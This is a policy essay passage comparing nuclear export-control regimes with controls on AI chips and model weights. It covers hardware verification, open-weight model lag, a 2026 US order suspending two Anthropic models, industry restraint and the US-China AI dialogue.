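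Belfield acknowledges that restrictions encourage smuggling and push excluded countries to make their own chips. He also accepts that those countries may see the agreement as another unfair division between haves and have-nots, and that China may regard it as hostile. He replies that the existing controls already create these problems and that the agreement would at least offer a way out. In 2024 he could also say that most assessments found diversion small and Chinese self-sufficiency years if not decades away. The later figures on rented chips show that China found a large, mostly legal alternative to imports.

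A more serious difficulty is who would be bound. The United States is the most important chip supplier and home to the leading AI developers. If it exempted its own companies from the agency's safeguards, other states would have the same grievance they have against the five recognised nuclear powers, without even Article VI's promise of disarmament in return. Accepting the safeguards would mean letting foreign inspectors check its most valuable companies. The agreement also depends on excluded states wanting the chips badly enough to accept inspection, and China's treatment of the H200 suggests China might prefer to do without them.

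### Checking chips through their hardware

An inspectorate for AI would need to know where chips are and what they are doing. The simplest proposal, which covers only location, has a trusted server send a chip a coded question and time the answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. A slow answer may mean that the chip is far away or just that the connection is bad.

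More ambitious designs would meter a chip's calculations or stop it working unless it regularly received a digital licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 such mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Data centre operators can already provide billing records and measure electricity use. When operators cooperate, software can identify AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to hide the training.

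Electricity use is a good clue for the largest sites. A data centre campus that draws 960 megawatts, such as Belfield's Amazon example, is impossible to hide. The new American rule applies at 750 chips, which would need only about one megawatt, a load that would not stand out in an ordinary industrial building. Enrichment can leave particles that inspectors find years later, whereas a finished computation leaves no physical trace outside the computer.

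The chips could record their own use. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its calculations, but its engineers built them to find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's software could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure meter would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough to be useful. If work began now, that would be between 2032 and 2034. Chips already in use would lack the meter, but most would be obsolete by then.

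Ansari argues that the hardware, like the seals that IAEA inspectors put on equipment, only has to reveal tampering, not prevent it. This standard is sensible, but a broken seal matters only if an inspector is allowed to check it and governments then act. The United States has no right to inspect data centres in China. Location checks would also add to Chinese suspicions. In 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied building.

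### Which nuclear practices would help

The Netherlands, Japan and the United States could easily copy denial notifications and the no-undercut rule. Both would be most useful for chipmaking equipment, since companies in all three countries compete for the same customers. They would add little for Nvidia's best chips, which have no close competitor outside the United States.

The NSG's list updates would be too slow for AI chips, since the United States has had to revise its main chip controls repeatedly in about four years. A performance limit set today may cover ordinary office equipment in a few years, or miss a new design that is just as useful as the chips it restricts. Governments would need a small technical body able to change the limits several times a year without a vote by dozens of members.

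Offering China membership is unlikely to work as an inducement either. China joined the NSG after the United States offered it reactors, and members could admit it because they wanted to stop the spread of weapons, not China's own nuclear programme. The chip controls aim to keep China behind in AI, so inviting China to help run them would make sense only if their purpose changed to preventing particular uses of AI that Beijing also fears, such as help with biological weapons.

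Delay is also less useful against Chinese AI than it can be against a weapons programme, which a government may eventually abandon. No plausible Chinese government will give up AI, so the controls can only slow China down, and their value depends on what others do in the meantime. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump has suggested allowing sales of Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Such a policy would try to keep China a few years behind indefinitely, which would work only as long as American chips improved at least as fast as Chinese ones.

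## What carries over to AI models

Chip controls limit who can train an advanced AI model. They do much less once somebody has trained one, because the finished model is a computer file containing the numbers that training adjusted, called weights or parameters. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive.

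Most leading American developers keep their best models "closed", meaning that the weights stay on servers they control and customers use the model over the internet. This lets them watch for misuse and cut a customer off. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. They cannot recall the weights, because they do not know who has copies, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

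The nearest nuclear equivalent to model weights is know-how, which suppliers controlled less well than anything else. The Zangger Committee's controls did not cover it, and A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands and later sold them. But a design still has to be built, and Libya had documents describing a bomb but no working plant to make the material for one. Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only computers to run it. A shortage of chips would limit how many copies they could run at once.

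Thieves can also copy weights that a company meant to keep closed. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. In 2024 no AI company met the third level, which would probably be enough to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees but not a foreign intelligence service.

### The American control on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first American attempt to license exports of model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that exporting an advanced model, even to a trusted company in an allied country, raises the risk of theft or diversion. The rule controlled weights because a model's basic design is often public, or easier to reconstruct than the weights are to retrain. Exporters would need a licence for every destination, with some exceptions. Officials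 would consider the country, the model's performance and the security measures the recipient had accepted.

The control covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Open-weight models were exempt, according to *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* by Akin Gump, another law firm. The NSG's dual-use guidelines have a similar exemption for technology in the public domain. Such an exemption is hard to avoid, since no licensing office can retrieve a published file. But under the AI control, a company might need permission to store its weights in a foreign data centre, while a competitor could publish an equally capable model for the whole world.

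Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* lists the control on model weights among the parts of the rule that the bureau decided not to enforce, so no company ever had to comply with it.

The threshold might not have covered the intended models anyway. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, which is below the threshold, though it labels the figure speculative. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2025, took about a fifth as many calculations to train as GPT-4 did in 2023, but it scores 20 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

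Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, object that computing power is a poor guide to what a model can do. They also call the security case for limiting the release of weights unsubstantiated, partly because an attacker can imitate a closed model by training another model on its answers. They would rather control the training data, since armies can use the personal data in commercial models for surveillance and targeting.

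The argument about computing power has held up well. The one about imitation is weaker, because a copy trained on a model's answers is not the original model, and a company can block a customer that seems to be making one. Still, competitors can learn something from every closed model on sale.

### The June 2026 order

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees and people inside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a specific frontier model. Both products run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had some of Fable 5's general-use safeguards lifted for a limited set of users.

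The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening, without trying to sort its customers by nationality.

Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity work. It replied that the method had found only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*). Two weeks later, the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*).

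A government can have a closed model withdrawn within hours, which is impossible for a centrifuge design or a published model. But the order applied to only one company. If Anthropic was right about other public models, the order deprived hundreds of millions of people of a product for more than two weeks while barely hindering attackers. Licensing officials have the same difficulty when they refuse a machine tool that a buyer can get elsewhere.

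### How far behind the open-weight models are

A restriction on a closed model loses much of its value once an open-weight model can do the same things. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. The margins of error are several points wide and overlap heavily, so the lag for any one pair of models is uncertain.

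Epoch's four-month figure measures how long ago closed models reached the level that open-weight models have now. Open-weight developers may need longer than that to reach today's best closed models. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Open-weight models also lag further behind closed models on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model on cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. Companies also test and use closed models before selling them, so comparing release dates understates the lead of closed models.

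### What a delay of a few months is worth

A delay of four to seven months is very short by nuclear standards. In the earlier invented example, the chance that the government gives up its weapons programme within that time is only about 2 to 4%. As with the chip controls, the delay helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare.

Cybersecurity offers the best opportunity to use a lead over open-weight models. Suppose a company finishes a model in January that can find serious flaws in widely used software, and an open-weight model will match it in July. If the company first gives its model only to the people who maintain that software, they have six months to repair the flaws before anyone can download an equivalent. If it sells the model to everyone in January, attackers get it at the same time as the maintainers. If it gives the model to nobody, the maintainers get no head start either.

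Anthropic took the first course when it limited the initial release of Mythos to key partners. Gold reports that it did so to secure the world's most critical software.

A six-month delay would help much less against a model that helped amateurs make biological weapons. Programmers can repair a software flaw in days, but hospitals and vaccine makers need far longer to prepare for a new disease, and the model would remain available after the delay ended. If outsiders stay a constant distance behind, they eventually get every dangerous ability. Restraint that aims only at delay therefore suits dangers that defenders can remove quickly. For other dangers, governments would have to prevent publication altogether.

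The lag could also grow. In 2024 Belfield expected that, if trends continued, the largest training runs would cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, more than almost any company could afford. He acknowledged that better algorithms could undermine this argument. The small training runs behind the recent Chinese models suggest that better algorithms already have, at least for developers willing to stay a few months behind.

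### Companies as a supplier group

Governments have no common rules on who may have an advanced model, so most of the restraint has come from companies. In September 2026 OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions of its model GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI was judging the customer as well as the product, as Anthropic did with Mythos and as an NSG member does with a dual-use sale. The US government has encouraged a little of this restraint. Gold describes an executive order that asks companies to give officials access to models with advanced cyber abilities up to 30 days before other partners get them, though companies may decline.

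Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something closer to a group that month. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment and that Elon Musk, the head of xAI, endorsed Amodei's view.

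Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he pointed out that Meta had held back a model of its own. Reluctant nuclear suppliers took much the same position in the 1970s. They were willing to give up particular sales but did not want others to set the conditions.

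AI companies have no equivalent of the trigger list or of denial notifications. They could copy the no-undercut rule fairly easily for their most dangerous functions. If Anthropic refused a customer access to a model without cyber safeguards, OpenAI would ask Anthropic why before accepting that customer. Each company would lose a few suspicious customers.

Developers would lose much more by slowing down. A developer that expects its competitors to release a model anyway has the same reason to go ahead as the outsider in the earlier payoff example. Competitors that agreed to hold back their products might also break competition law, which would give the old complaint about a suppliers' cartel some legal force.

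A slowdown would also use up the lead that makes restraint worthwhile. Suppose closed and open-weight models both gain one point a month on some index, and the open-weight ones are eight points behind. If closed developers halve their pace while open-weight developers keep theirs, the lead disappears in 16 months, or in eight if the closed developers stop completely. Open-weight developers would probably slow down too, since they learn from the leaders, but nobody knows by how much.

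### Who is outside, and what might make them comply

Meta would be the easier holdout to deal with because it is an American company, and the June order suggests that Washington could restrict its models just as quickly. But President Trump has shown little interest in general rules. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation that might restrain AI and would not allow it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. He also acknowledged that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management. His administration seems willing to act against a particular model but not to join a group that would set conditions for all models.

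Chinese open-weight developers are the outside suppliers that matter most. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek make many of the strongest downloadable models, and an American order would not stop them from publishing. Publishing also probably loses them little revenue, because customers who want the best model can already pay an American company for it.

Belfield proposes offering companies advanced chips in return for oversight, which might include testing models before a regulator allows their release. This would be a strong incentive for a company short of computing power. But judging by its treatment of the H200, China's government may not let its companies accept.

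China's own vulnerability may be a better reason for it to comply. Anyone who downloads a Chinese model that can attack hospital computers can use it against Chinese hospitals. Like an outsider in the payoff example with more to lose than to gain, Beijing could decide that it isn't worth releasing models that help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks if American companies hold back too. It can stop Chinese companies from publishing them. American officials are badly placed to persuade Beijing, because they are also trying to keep China behind in AI.

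None of these inducements can influence people who have already downloaded a model. Nuclear suppliers found it much easier to stop a sale before anyone had signed a contract. For open-weight models, restraint can work only before the developer publishes the weights.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China, the two governments that would matter most to any such restraint, began a formal dialogue on AI in September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, uses the American name for the dialogue because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official accounts, which are nearly the same except that China's uses "AI". The two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in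 November, and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described somewhat wider aims in a speech before the November summit. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. He spoke of the incident channel as something they were still setting up.

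Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

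Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed on one principle, that a human should be involved in any major military action that uses AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in the same interview he called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

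Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the US and China could use the channel, both governments would have to make their companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows.

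A warning after an incident would help prevent a crisis, but it would not stop anyone from getting a dangerous model. The proposed exchange on testing could do more for supplier restraint, because two governments that used similar tests might agree that a particular model was too dangerous to publish. Rivalry alone does not rule out such an agreement, since the United States and the Soviet Union belonged to the same nuclear supplier group during the Cold War. But they mostly restricted what other countries could buy, while China and the United States would have to restrict what their own companies release.
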